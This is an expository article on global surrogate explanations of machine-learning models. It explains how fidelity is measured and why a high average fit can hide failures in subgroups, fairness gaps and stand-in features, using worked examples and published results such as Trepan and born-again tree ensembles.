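# The limits of global surrogate explanations of machine-learning models

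## What a global surrogate is and how its fit is measured

A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the predictions of a complicated one. The complicated model might be a neural network or a combination of several hundred decision trees. The surrogate is usually simple enough to understand by reading it, such as a single small tree, a short list of rules or a linear formula. People use the surrogate to draw conclusions about the model it imitates, and it is easy to miss that some of these conclusions are unsound.

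A predictive model takes features that describe a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or tomorrow's forecast temperature, and predicts an outcome. Below, y stands for the actual outcome, f for the complicated model and g for the surrogate. f is usually called a black-box model because people can feed it cases and collect its predictions but cannot easily see how it arrives at them. Some models are hard to interpret because of their size. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of many decision trees. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) points out that each path through each tree is a rule a person could follow, but the aggregate of all the trees is very hard to interpret. In other cases, outsiders can send queries to the model but cannot see inside it, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*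 (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) calls black-box access. A surrogate needs only queries, so it can be used in both situations.

A model may need explaining even if its predictions are good. The *Introduction* to the standard textbook, Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (3rd ed., 2025), gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The flaw did not lower the classifier's score on test images, so the score could not reveal it. The chapter *Goals of Interpretability* adds other motives. A person whose loan application a model has rejected needs grounds to contest the rejection, and researchers who trained random forests to predict almond yields wanted to know how fertilizer affected the predicted yield. Vidal and Ferry repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start whenever possible, but they add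 that in many situations a more complex model predicts better and then has to be explained afterwards.

### Training the copy

The procedure is short. Molnar's running example, which he sets out in *Data and Models*, is a model that predicts tomorrow's number of bicycle rentals from weather forecasts, the season and the number of bikes rented the day before. The data cover 728 days. Of the four types of model that he tried, a support vector machine, whose fitted form is hard to read, had the lowest error. To explain it with a surrogate, an analyst would do the following:

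1. Choose a dataset. The days that served to train the black box will do, and so will other days of the same sort. Only the features matter here, and the analyst can drop the column of actual rentals.
2. Run f on every day and record its prediction.
3. Pick a readable type of model for g and train it on the same features, with f's predictions in the place where the actual rentals would normally go.
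4. Measure how closely g's predictions match f's, preferably on held-out data, meaning cases that took no part in training g.
5. If the match is close enough, read g as an account of f.

Building a surrogate differs from ordinary model-building in the training target used in step 3. Mairhöfer and colleagues call this approach "oracle coaching", where the oracle is the black box. They used the same algorithm to grow two decision trees, training one on the recorded outcomes and the other on a random forest's predictions. The first is an ordinary predictive model and the second is a surrogate, although nobody could tell which was which by looking at the trees. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* makes a similar comparison on French motor-insurance data among a traditional generalized linear model (the type of formula that insurers have long used), a boosted-tree model, and a second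 generalized linear model that serves as the boosted trees' surrogate.

A small example shows how a surrogate tree learns to imitate f. Suppose f predicts 2,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 7,000 rentals for four days, ordered from coldest to warmest, and the tree may split only once, on temperature. The algorithm tries every cut point. For each cut, it assigns the days on each side the average of f's predictions for them, then adds up the squared errors. The middle cut gives predictions of 3,000 for the two colder days and 6,000 for the two warmer ones. Each is off by 1,000, so the squared errors total 4 million. Either of the other cuts gives about 4.7 million, so the algorithm chooses the middle one. With more days and features, it would repeat the search within each resulting group until a stopping rule ended the growth.

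Other types of surrogate work differently. A linear surrogate has the form

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p,$$

where each coefficient β gives the change in g's prediction for one unit of a feature. It is easy to read, but it cannot represent a feature whose effect bends, or depends on another feature, unless the analyst adds a term for that. Some hybrids grow a tree and fit a small linear model in each leaf, which may save many splits. In every case there is a tension between closeness and simplicity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses it as an optimisation problem, which amounts to choosing the g that minimises

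$$\text{mismatch}(g, f) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g).$$

Complexity might be measured by the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much closeness to the black box the analyst will give up for a simpler surrogate. When λ is near zero, the best surrogate may be a tree so large that it is no easier to read than the black box.

A global surrogate has to match f across the whole dataset, whereas a local surrogate, such as one built with the widely used method LIME, has to match it only near the one case whose prediction is being explained. *Context-Adaptive Inference* notes that one simple model covering the whole dataset may smooth over regions where f behaves quite differently.

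### Measuring the match

The general word for closeness between g and f is fidelity, and the usual way of computing it depends on what f returns. When f assigns cases to classes (spam or not spam), fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which the two models give the same class:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } g(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n}.$$

When f returns numbers, exact agreement is too much to ask, and the common measure is R-squared:

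$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}.$$

Here x_i stands for the features of case i, n for the number of cases and f̄ for the average of f's predictions. The numerator is the sum of g's squared errors in copying f. The denominator is the same sum for a copy that always returns f̄. In the toy case, f̄ is 4,500 and the denominator is 13 million, so R-squared is 1 − 4/13, or about 0.69. This means the one-split tree accounts for about 69% of the variance in f's predictions. A perfect copy scores 1, a copy that always returns f̄ scores 0, and a copy with a larger total squared error than that scores below 0.

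The calculation does not use the number of bicycles that people actually rented on those four days, so R-squared would still be 0.69 if f had been wildly wrong about all of them. Most readers know R-squared from ordinary regression, where the target is the outcome and a high value means that the model predicts the outcome well. A surrogate's fidelity is measured with the same formula, but the target is f's prediction. The statement "the surrogate has an R-squared of 0.9" does not specify which target was used.

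### Craven and Shavlik's tree extraction

The idea goes back to the mid-1990s at least. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm by the name of Trepan, which builds a decision tree from a trained neural network. It begins as above, by replacing the labels of the network's training examples with the network's own classifications. What it adds is a supply of new cases. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each split divides the remaining examples, and the lowest splits may rest on a handful. Trepan gets round this by generating artificial cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and running the network on them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split. (It draws the values of each feature separately, so some artificial cases may combine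 values that never occur together in life.)

Trepan also has a rule for where to grow the tree next. It expands the node with the highest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those cases. In other words, the algorithm works on the regions where many cases and a poor match coincide. So fidelity within a part of the data is as old as the method, even though the results that Craven and Shavlik published are averages over whole test sets.

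They tested the algorithm on four classification tasks, limited each tree to 15 internal nodes, and reported fidelity separately from accuracy, which is agreement with the real labels. C4.5 is a conventional algorithm that grows trees directly from those labels.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
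| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding task, Trepan's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155. Craven and Shavlik used such counts as a proxy for comprehensibility, which they considered hard to measure directly.

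The promoter row is unusual because the tree agreed with the real labels more often (87.6%) than with the network it was supposed to copy (85.7%). A reader who saw only the accuracy would rightly think the tree a rather good classifier, but it was the weakest of the four as a description of the network, and gave a different answer from the network in about one case in seven.

### What a reader may conclude

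It is unclear whether 85.7% is enough, because nobody has established whether a surrogate should explain 50%, 80% or 99% of the variance in the black box's predictions before an analyst trusts it. This is one of three warnings Molnar gives about the method. If R-squared is close to 1, one might as well replace the black box with the surrogate, and if it is close to 0, the surrogate explains nothing.

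He also warns that a surrogate may match the black box closely for one subset of the data and poorly for another, so it may not explain the model equally well for everyone it covers. Conclusions drawn from a surrogate are about the model, not the data, because the surrogate is trained without the real outcome. A surrogate can therefore be a valid account of a bad black box, though few people would find that account useful.

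That last warning separates the model from the world. Statements about the model need dividing once more, because what a model outputs and how it produces the output are different matters. Take the one-split tree from the toy case, which gives 3,000 rentals for cold days and 6,000 for warm ones. Someone who reads it could come away with any of three beliefs:

- **About outputs:** f predicts roughly 6,000 rentals on warm days and 3,000 on cold ones.
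- **About mechanism:** f works by looking at the temperature.
- **About the world:** warm weather gets people onto bicycles.

Fidelity is direct evidence for the belief about outputs, at least for cases like those in the dataset, but much weaker evidence for the belief about mechanism. Suppose f ignores temperature and relies on the season. Warm days mostly fall in summer, so a tree that splits on temperature would still match f's predictions fairly well, and you couldn't tell from its R-squared that it had the wrong feature. Mairhöfer and colleagues make the general point that oracle coaching establishes similarity only at the level of predictions, and that high similarity there does not imply that the two models rely on similar decision structures. Mechanistic faithfulness is a separate property, which g has if it reaches its predictions from the same features and steps as f. Testing for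 it requires some knowledge of what goes on inside f.

A belief about the world is even further removed from the surrogate. In the sciences, a simplified model and a detailed one usually have the same target, some phenomenon in the world, but as *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) observes, a surrogate's target is another model. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's book, describes layers in which people capture the world as data, train a model on the data, and put a method of interpretation on top. A surrogate belongs to the top layer. To draw a conclusion about the world from it, one has to argue that g matches f, that f has captured the pattern in the data, and that the pattern means what it appears to mean.

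The last of those steps can fail even when the others hold. *Goals of Interpretability* describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for emergency-room patients with pneumonia if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, but asthma is a known risk factor. The patients who had it did better because doctors gave them antibiotics earlier and more aggressively, and the model's features did not include that treatment. The researchers noticed the rule because the model happened to be readable. If it had been a black box, a surrogate with perfect fidelity would have reproduced the same rule, and a doctor who took it for a fact about asthma might have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive.

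## What a good average fit does and does not guarantee

Fidelity is a single figure for a whole dataset, but people tend to use it to answer narrower questions, such as whether the surrogate is right about one group of customers or whether f relies on the feature at the top of the tree. For any f and g, algebra alone gives the range of possible answers at a given level of fidelity. Measurement is needed to find out how often real surrogates fall at the bad end of that range.

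### Agreement inside a subset

Take a black box that assigns classes, and divide the data into subsets. Write p_k for the share of cases in subset k and F_k for the subset fidelity, the rate at which g and f agree on those cases alone. Each agreement falls in exactly one subset, so overall fidelity is the size-weighted average

$$F = \sum_k p_k F_k.$$

Large subsets dominate this average. To see how little it promises a small one, pick a subset with share p and fidelity F_S, and suppose that g agrees with f on every single case outside it. The other cases cannot contribute more than that, so F is at most pF_S + (1 − p). Rearranging gives a floor:

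$$F_S \geq 1 - \frac{1-F}{p}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero. The two models disagree on a share 1 − F of all cases, and all of those cases might lie in the subset.

| Overall fidelity | Floor for half of the data | Floor for a fifth | Floor for a tenth | Floor for a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

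A surrogate with 95% fidelity may disagree with the black box on half the cases in a group that makes up 10% of the data, or on every case in a group that makes up 5%.

In a less extreme case, a bank's model approves or rejects 1,000 loan applications, 900 from salaried applicants and 100 from self-employed ones. The surrogate agrees with the model on 97% of the salaried cases (873) and 60% of the self-employed cases (60). Overall fidelity is 93.3%, which most people would call good, but 40 of the 67 disagreements concern the self-employed, who are a tenth of the applicants. With the same overall fidelity, agreement on the self-employed cases could have been as low as 33%, if all 67 disagreements had been in that group.

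The weighting also affects how an algorithm builds the surrogate. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan grows a tree by expanding the leaf with the highest product of reach (the share of cases that arrive at the leaf) and disagreement with the model. If these two groups were leaves, the self-employed leaf would score 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 and the salaried leaf 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027, so Trepan would expand the self-employed leaf first. If disagreement among the salaried were 5%, their leaf would score 0.045 and be expanded first, even though the disagreement rate would be eight times as high among the self-employed.

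No argument can raise the floor if only F and p are known. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the same problem for ordinary prediction error. They look for the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a given share of the data, which equals the average loss over the cases with the highest losses that make up that share. For a surrogate, the loss is one when it disagrees with f and zero when it agrees. The cases with the highest losses are then the disagreements, so the worst subset of share p has a disagreement rate of (1 − F)/p, capped at one, which gives the same floor.

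A subset chosen this way may contain cases with nothing in common. Li and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose the attributes that define a subpopulation, such as age and race. This restriction can make the worst case milder but never more severe. They prefer it to a fixed list of groups because errors can concentrate in combinations of attributes. On a dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, a model's error varied significantly across groups defined by both age and race, which breakdowns by age alone and by race alone did not reveal.

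Li and colleagues also start from an acceptable loss and find the smallest share of the data for which the worst case stays within it. For disagreement, that share is 1 − F divided by the acceptable rate. If F is 95% and the analyst will accept 20% disagreement, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the data. For the warfarin data, they suggest a share of 5%, the size of the smallest group of patients of one race aged 50 or over. Guaranteeing 80% agreement for every group of that size would require an overall fidelity of 99%.

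Even a very simple surrogate can reach this floor. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a black-box logistic-regression model on a public dataset to predict whether intensive-care patients would die. The model predicted survival for 96% of the test patients. A surrogate that always predicts survival would therefore have 96% fidelity to the model, but it would disagree with the model about the 4% of patients predicted to die. Its fidelity for those patients would be zero, which is the floor for a group of that size at 96% overall fidelity.

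There is reason to expect a surrogate's disagreements with f to cluster, because a surrogate is simple by design and will fail where f does something that its simple form cannot express. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning how much of the feature space it has to describe. Among surrogates of a given type, the best one for a region must fit that region at least as well as the best global one does, because the global surrogate is itself one of the candidates.

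In their experiments, they trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted logistic regressions to the network's predictions inside circles of various sizes around one chosen case. As the circle shrank, fidelity rose and then levelled off. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones, so a person who read the widest model would have got the direction of that feature's effect wrong for the case at the centre.

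### R-squared inside a group

When f returns numbers, R-squared can conceal a total failure inside every group at once, which an agreement rate cannot do.

Suppose half the days in the bicycle data are winter days and half are summer days. Counting in hundreds of rentals, f's predictions average 10 in winter and 20 in summer, with a standard deviation of 2 within each season. The surrogate has one split, on season, and returns 10 or 20. Its mean squared error in copying f is the variance within a season, 2² = 4. The total variance of f's predictions is that 4 plus the variance between the two seasonal averages, which lie 5 either side of the overall mean and so add 5² = 25. Hence

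$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4}{29} \approx 0.86.$$

Within either winter or summer alone, the error is still 4 and the variance is also 4, so R-squared is 0. This surrogate is adequate for explaining why f predicts more rentals in July than in January, but it can't explain why f predicts more for one July day than for another.

The general relation comes from adding up squared errors group by group and dividing by the total variance:

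$$1 - R^2 = \sum_k \frac{p_k \, \text{Var}_k(f)}{\text{Var}(f)} \left(1 - R_k^2\right).$$

Var_k(f) is the variance of f's predictions inside group k, and R_k² is R-squared computed on that group with the group's own mean. In the example, each season's weight is 0.5 × 4/29, or about 0.07, so an R-squared of zero in both seasons lowers the overall R-squared by only 0.14. The weights shrink as the groups' averages move farther apart. A surrogate can even reverse the direction of every difference within a season and still have a respectable overall R-squared. If g moved half a unit below the seasonal average for every unit f moved above it, its mean squared error would be 9, and its R-squared would be −1.25 inside each season but 0.69 overall.

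Computing R-squared separately for each group can also mislead. Suppose that on weekdays in January f has a standard deviation of 10 rentals, and g misses it by 10 rentals on a typical day. R-squared for those days is 0. On summer weekends f has a standard deviation of 500 rentals and g misses by 150, so R-squared is 1 − 150²/500², or 0.91. The summer weekends have a much higher R-squared, but their error is fifteen times as large. A low R-squared in a subset may mean only that f varied little there, so it should be reported with the size of the error in the units of the prediction.

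### The difference between two groups' positive rates

A common measure of whether a model treats two groups alike is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of the two groups to which the model gives the positive class (an approved loan, say). Anyone who can query the model f can compute its gap directly. A regulator or customer who sees only the surrogate can compute only the surrogate's gap, which may not be close to f's.

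Balagopalan and colleagues prove an exact relation between them. For each case let ε be g's prediction minus f's, with the positive class as 1 and the negative class as 0. It is +1 where g says yes and f says no, −1 where g says no and f says yes, and 0 where they agree. Within each group, g's positive rate is f's positive rate plus the average of ε, and subtracting one group from the other gives

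$$\text{gap}(g) = \text{gap}(f) + \bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_0,$$

where the bars denote averages over group 1 and group 0. The surrogate therefore reports the right gap exactly when its average signed error is the same in both groups.

The sign matters because an agreement rate ignores it. Each row of the following table is a possible surrogate, with made-up figures.

| Errors | Fidelity in groups 1 and 0 | f's positive rates | g's positive rates | Gap in f | Gap in g |
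|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All upward in group 1, all downward in group 0 | 90%, 90% | 40%, 40% | 50%, 30% | 0 points | 20 points |
| All downward in group 1, all upward in group 0 | 90%, 90% | 50%, 30% | 40%, 40% | 20 points | 0 points |
| All upward in both groups | 90%, 90% | 40%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Half upward and half downward in group 1, none in group 0 | 80%, 100% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 0 points | 0 points |

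The surrogate in the top row wrongly suggests that the model favours group 1, and the surrogate in the next row wrongly suggests that the model treats the groups equally. Both have a fidelity of 90% in each group, so both would pass a check for equal subset fidelity. The surrogate in the last row would fail that check because its fidelity differs by 20 points between the groups, but its positive rates match the model's.

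Subset fidelity still limits how far the surrogate's gap between two groups can be from the black box's. A group's average signed error cannot exceed its disagreement rate in either direction, so the two gaps can differ by at most the sum of the groups' disagreement rates. This limit is 20 points in the table's upper rows. For the bank's surrogate it is 3 + 40 = 43 points, which makes the surrogate close to useless for judging whether the bank treats salaried and self-employed applicants alike.

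Balagopalan and colleagues say that g can be written as f plus an error when the surrogate has learned to imitate the black box with high fidelity. That condition is unnecessary, because any two models differ by some error on each case, so the identity holds even for a terrible surrogate. The researchers also checked the identity on surrogate trees and found that the two sides matched perfectly, as they must. The gaps in agreement on real data have to be measured, and for global surrogates the researchers found that they ran from almost nothing to more than ten points below the average. They note that similar theorems hold for other definitions of fairness, but some of those need the real outcome. Equal opportunity, for example, covers only people whose true outcome was positive, such as borrowers who repaid, and a dataset assembled for training a surrogate may not record who they were.

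### Correlated features

Correlation between features can also lead a surrogate to use the wrong one, as with the tree that split on temperature when f relied on the season. A simple case shows how high the R-squared of such a surrogate can be.

Suppose f depends on one feature only, x₁, and rises in a straight line with it. A second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. Scale both features and f to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that f(x) = x₁. Now fit a linear surrogate that has access only to x₂. The least-squares slope is the covariance of f with x₂ divided by the variance of x₂, which is 0.95, so g(x) = 0.95x₂. The variance left unexplained is 1 − 0.95², and so

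$$R^2 = 0.95^2 \approx 0.90.$$

The surrogate g accounts for 90% of the variance in f's predictions using a feature that f ignores, but it does not correctly predict how f would respond if either feature changed alone. If x₂ increases by one unit while x₁ is held fixed, g changes by 0.95 and f does not change. If only x₁ increases by one unit, f changes by one unit and g stays the same.

Testing on held-out data will not reveal this, because cases from the same source have the same correlation. The two models differ sharply only where x₁ and x₂ are far apart, as when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. With a correlation of 0.95, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so such a case is more than six standard deviations from the mean. If the features are roughly normally distributed, a dataset of ordinary size will not contain one.

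This example depends on the surrogate having no access to x₁. A linear surrogate with both features would use x₁, which fits f perfectly. But analysts sometimes leave features out, either to keep the surrogate short or because they do not have them. Even when both features are available, a small tree may split on a stand-in because one threshold on it separates f's predictions better than one threshold on any single feature that f uses. Requiring a high R-squared offers little protection. In the linear case, a cut-off of 0.90 still admits any stand-in whose correlation with the true feature is above about 0.95.

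Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity on the data can mislead people about which features f uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) states a theorem to this effect and traces the danger to features that a surrogate can reconstruct from the others. For example, if x₂ were an exact copy of x₁ in every recorded case, a surrogate that used only x₂ would match f every time, even if f used only x₁.

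### The surrogate and the real outcome

A surrogate's training never involves y, but its error on y is tied to f's. Write RMSE for the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference. On any one set of cases,

$$\left|\text{RMSE}(f,y) - \text{RMSE}(f,g)\right| \leq \text{RMSE}(g,y) \leq \text{RMSE}(f,y) + \text{RMSE}(f,g).$$

The values of f, g and y on all n cases form three points in n-dimensional space, and the RMSE between any two of them is the distance between their points divided by √n. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together (the triangle inequality). So if f has an RMSE of 700 against the real number of rentals, and g has an RMSE of 300 against f, then g's RMSE against the real number is between 400 and 1,000.

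Classification error rates obey the same rule, since the surrogate g can be wrong only where the model f is wrong or where g disagrees with f. The rule can leave a wide range of possible error rates. In Craven and Shavlik's results on the promoter task, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree disagreed with it on 14.3%. The tree's actual error rate was 12.4%, but those two figures alone were consistent with anything from 4.9% to 23.7%.

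To see where in the range g will fall, expand the square:

$$\overline{(g-y)^2} = \overline{(g-f)^2} + \overline{(f-y)^2} + 2\,\overline{(g-f)(f-y)}.$$

The bars denote averages over cases. The product at the end depends on whether g differs from f where f is wrong. An ideal black box would predict the true average outcome for each combination of features (the conditional mean of y). Its errors, y − f, would then be pure chance and average zero at every x. Because g − f depends only on x, the product would also average zero, and the average squared errors would add. In the bicycle example, g would then miss the real rentals by √(700² + 300²), or about 762.

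Without the product, g affects only the term for its distance from f. The g closest to f is therefore also the g closest to y. If f is ideal in this sense, the best surrogate of any given type, such as a linear formula or a tree with eight leaves, is also the best model of that type for predicting the outcome directly.

A surrogate is hard to interpret when f is very accurate, because a tree trained to copy f will resemble one trained on the actual rentals without using f. The tree's high fidelity then shows that f has learned the broad pattern in the data and that a tree can express this pattern, but it reveals little about anything peculiar to f.

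A real black box has some systematic error b, so f(x) = m(x) + b(x), where m is the true conditional mean. The surrogate therefore approximates m + b, whereas a model trained directly on the outcomes approximates m. If both are linear models fitted by least squares, the surrogate's coefficients exactly equal the direct model's coefficients plus the coefficients from fitting the same type of formula to b. The same is true of the leaf values in a tree whose splits are already fixed, because each leaf returns an average. If f overpredicts by an average of 400 rentals on warm days, the surrogate's leaf for warm days will be 400 too high.

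A simple surrogate can capture only the behavior of the original model that its form can express. Suppose the original model is badly wrong only on a few rainy public holidays. A surrogate tree with four leaves will average those days with hundreds of others, so the error will almost disappear from the surrogate. If the flaws an auditor most wants to find are this narrow, the surrogate will leave them out.

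All of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, chance affects the two trees differently. If daily rentals vary by 700 for reasons that the features do not capture, the average of 50 days in one leaf of a directly trained tree will be off by about 700/√50, or 100 rentals. The surrogate's leaf averages f's predictions instead, which do not contain this noise except for the part that f absorbed during its own training. An analyst can also use f to label as many new cases as desired, as Trepan does. A surrogate may therefore predict y better than a directly trained tree of the same kind, as Trepan's trees did, or worse if b is large. A three-way comparison of models on insurance data, like that of the Society of Actuaries, can show which effect is larger in a particular case.

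The argument also requires f to return an average outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability, so it does not apply when f assigns classes. Suppose the true probability of repayment is 0.6 throughout some region. If the black box rounds this to "will repay", the surrogate is trained only on yeses there. By squared error, the best surrogate in that region then returns 1, while the best direct model returns 0.6. The rounding has become part of b. This kind of rounding is common practice, and Balagopalan and colleagues rounded their black boxes' probabilities at 0.5 before training their global surrogates.

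### Exact copies of tree ensembles

Every gap described earlier arises because the surrogate g differs from the model f, so one remedy is to build a surrogate that matches the model exactly, which is possible for some models. In a forest of decision trees, every split compares one feature with a threshold. Together the thresholds divide the feature space into a finite number of regions, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere within a region. A single tree that separates these regions and assigns each one the forest's answer will therefore match the forest on every possible input.

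*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest decision tree that reproduces a forest's predictions exactly. If the forest gives the same prediction throughout a region, the region needs no further splits. Otherwise the algorithm considers splitting it at the available thresholds, finds the smallest exact tree for each of the two pieces, and keeps the split that gives the smallest combined tree. It stores the solution for each region to avoid solving it twice, and uses bounds to skip splits that cannot improve the result.

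The difficulty is the number of regions. Ten features with nine thresholds each already make ten billion. Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, as Vidal and colleagues proved, and in their experiments the running time grew exponentially with the number of features. No known method for an NP-hard problem stays fast on all large instances, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard.

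They tested the algorithm on six datasets, with small forests of ten trees that had at most eight leaves each.

| Model | Leaves, averaged over six datasets | Certain to match the forest on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Original forest, all ten trees together | 51 | – |
| Exact tree of the smallest depth | 567 | Yes |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227 | Yes |
| Exact tree of the smallest depth, after pruning | 33 | No |

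Results for individual datasets varied considerably around the averages. On three of the datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest, and in one case it had 12 leaves against the forest's 43. On a breast-cancer dataset, the smallest exact tree had 890 leaves and took 23 minutes to find. A faster version of the algorithm still guarantees an exact match but no longer finds the smallest tree. On the same data, it took about a second and produced a tree with about 50% more leaves.

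Much of the exact copy's size comes from branches for cases that do not exist. The forest would classify a pregnant man, for example, because its trees classify any combination of values, and an exact copy has to reproduce that result. Vidal and colleagues therefore tried removing each split that had no training cases on one side, which cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, since none of them took the removed branches, but it can disagree on new cases. On the breast-cancer data, its test accuracy was 94.6% and the forest's was 95.3%, so the two disagreed on some test cases. Averaged over the six datasets, the difference in accuracy was a tenth of a percentage point.

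Vidal and Ferry describe later methods that require an exact match only in plausible regions of the feature space, such as those that resemble the data, and related methods that shrink the forest itself without changing its predictions. It is unclear how far these methods can simplify a model. *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing tree ensembles, says that the exact single tree may still be large in practice and that building one is no longer an attempt to simplify. Vidal and colleagues considered an exact tree typically infeasible for neural networks.

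Where an exact and readable copy exists, it agrees with f in every subset and has the same positive rates. Its output also cannot depend on a stand-in feature that f ignores, because it matches f on all inputs, including combinations that never occur. The copy may still reach its answers by different steps from the forest. In one example from Vidal and colleagues, the exact tree begins with a split that none of the forest's trees begins with, and following a path down a single tree is a different procedure from taking a vote among ten. The copy makes the same mistakes as the forest in predicting the real outcome, so it is exactly as accurate.

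## How much the fit differs between groups in real datasets

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still fail completely on a small group, but only by measuring fidelity within groups can we find out whether real surrogates come close to this. In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues trained black-box models on four public datasets, trained surrogates to copy those models, and compared the surrogates' fidelity between the sexes or between racial groups.

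| Dataset | What the black box predicts | Records | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes |
| Bar passage | Whether a law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups |
| Intensive care | Whether a patient dies in the unit | 21,139 | Two sexes |
| Reoffending | Whether a defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Two racial groups |

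The researchers split each dataset at random, using 50% of the records to train the black box, 30% to train the surrogate, 10% to choose the surrogate's settings, and the held-out 10% to test both models. For each dataset, they trained two black boxes, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. For each black box, they trained two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model. The additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can represent a nonlinear effect but not one that depends on another feature. None of the models used sex or race as inputs, and the researchers used them only to sort the test cases into groups.

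They defined the fidelity gap in two ways. The first is how far the worst-served group falls below the overall figure, and the second is the average difference between pairs of groups:

$$\Delta = \max_k \,(F - F_k), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{j<k} |F_j - F_k|.$$

F is overall fidelity, F_k is fidelity in group k, and G is the number of groups. For the bank whose surrogate agreed with its model on 97% of salaried and 60% of self-employed applicants, the first gap is 33.3 points and the second is 37. If the two rates were swapped, the second gap would still be 37 points but the first would be only 3.7, because salaried applicants make up nine-tenths of the data and overall fidelity would be close to theirs.

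Balagopalan and colleagues computed the gaps for both the agreement rate, which they call accuracy, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC uses the scores that the surrogate gives cases before it turns those scores into classes. If one case is picked at random from those the black box classed as positive and another from those it classed as negative, AUROC is the probability that the surrogate gives the positive case the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and ranking every positive case above every negative one gives 100%.

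### The size of the gaps

The table gives their results for global surrogates, in percentage points. The AUROC columns hold the average difference between pairs of groups.

| Dataset | Black box | Worst group below average accuracy: additive model | Worst group below average accuracy: tree | AUROC gap: additive model | AUROC gap: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
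| Income | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bar passage | Logistic regression | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Bar passage | Neural network | 13.5 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| Intensive care | Neural network | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

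Most of the accuracy gaps are small. In 13 of the 16 combinations the worst-served group was at most 1.5 points below average, and the median shortfall was 0.9 points. The three larger shortfalls all come from the bar-passage data. The largest, 13.5 points, is serious. Overall agreement was about 93% in a variant of the experiment, and if it was similar here, the surrogate agreed with the network on only about 79% of the worst-served group. (For the local method LIME the largest shortfall was 21.4 points, also on bar passage, and giving extra weight to the cases that LIME first got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets.)

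The near-zero gaps for additive models that copied a logistic regression are expected. A logistic regression adds up one straight-line effect per feature, which an additive model can reproduce almost perfectly, so the two models disagree too little for the fit to differ much between groups. A small tree has to approximate the same straight lines with steps, and its shortfall was larger on three of the four datasets.

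In the intensive-care data, the size of the gap between the sexes depended on the measure. When the tree copied the logistic regression, its accuracy differed by 1.2 points between the sexes and its AUROC by 8.1. Agreement was easy to achieve because the logistic regression predicted survival for nearly everyone, whereas AUROC depends entirely on how well the tree separates the few predicted deaths from the rest. The logistic regression was less uneven than the tree, with a gap of 3.6 points between the sexes in its AUROC for predicting actual deaths.

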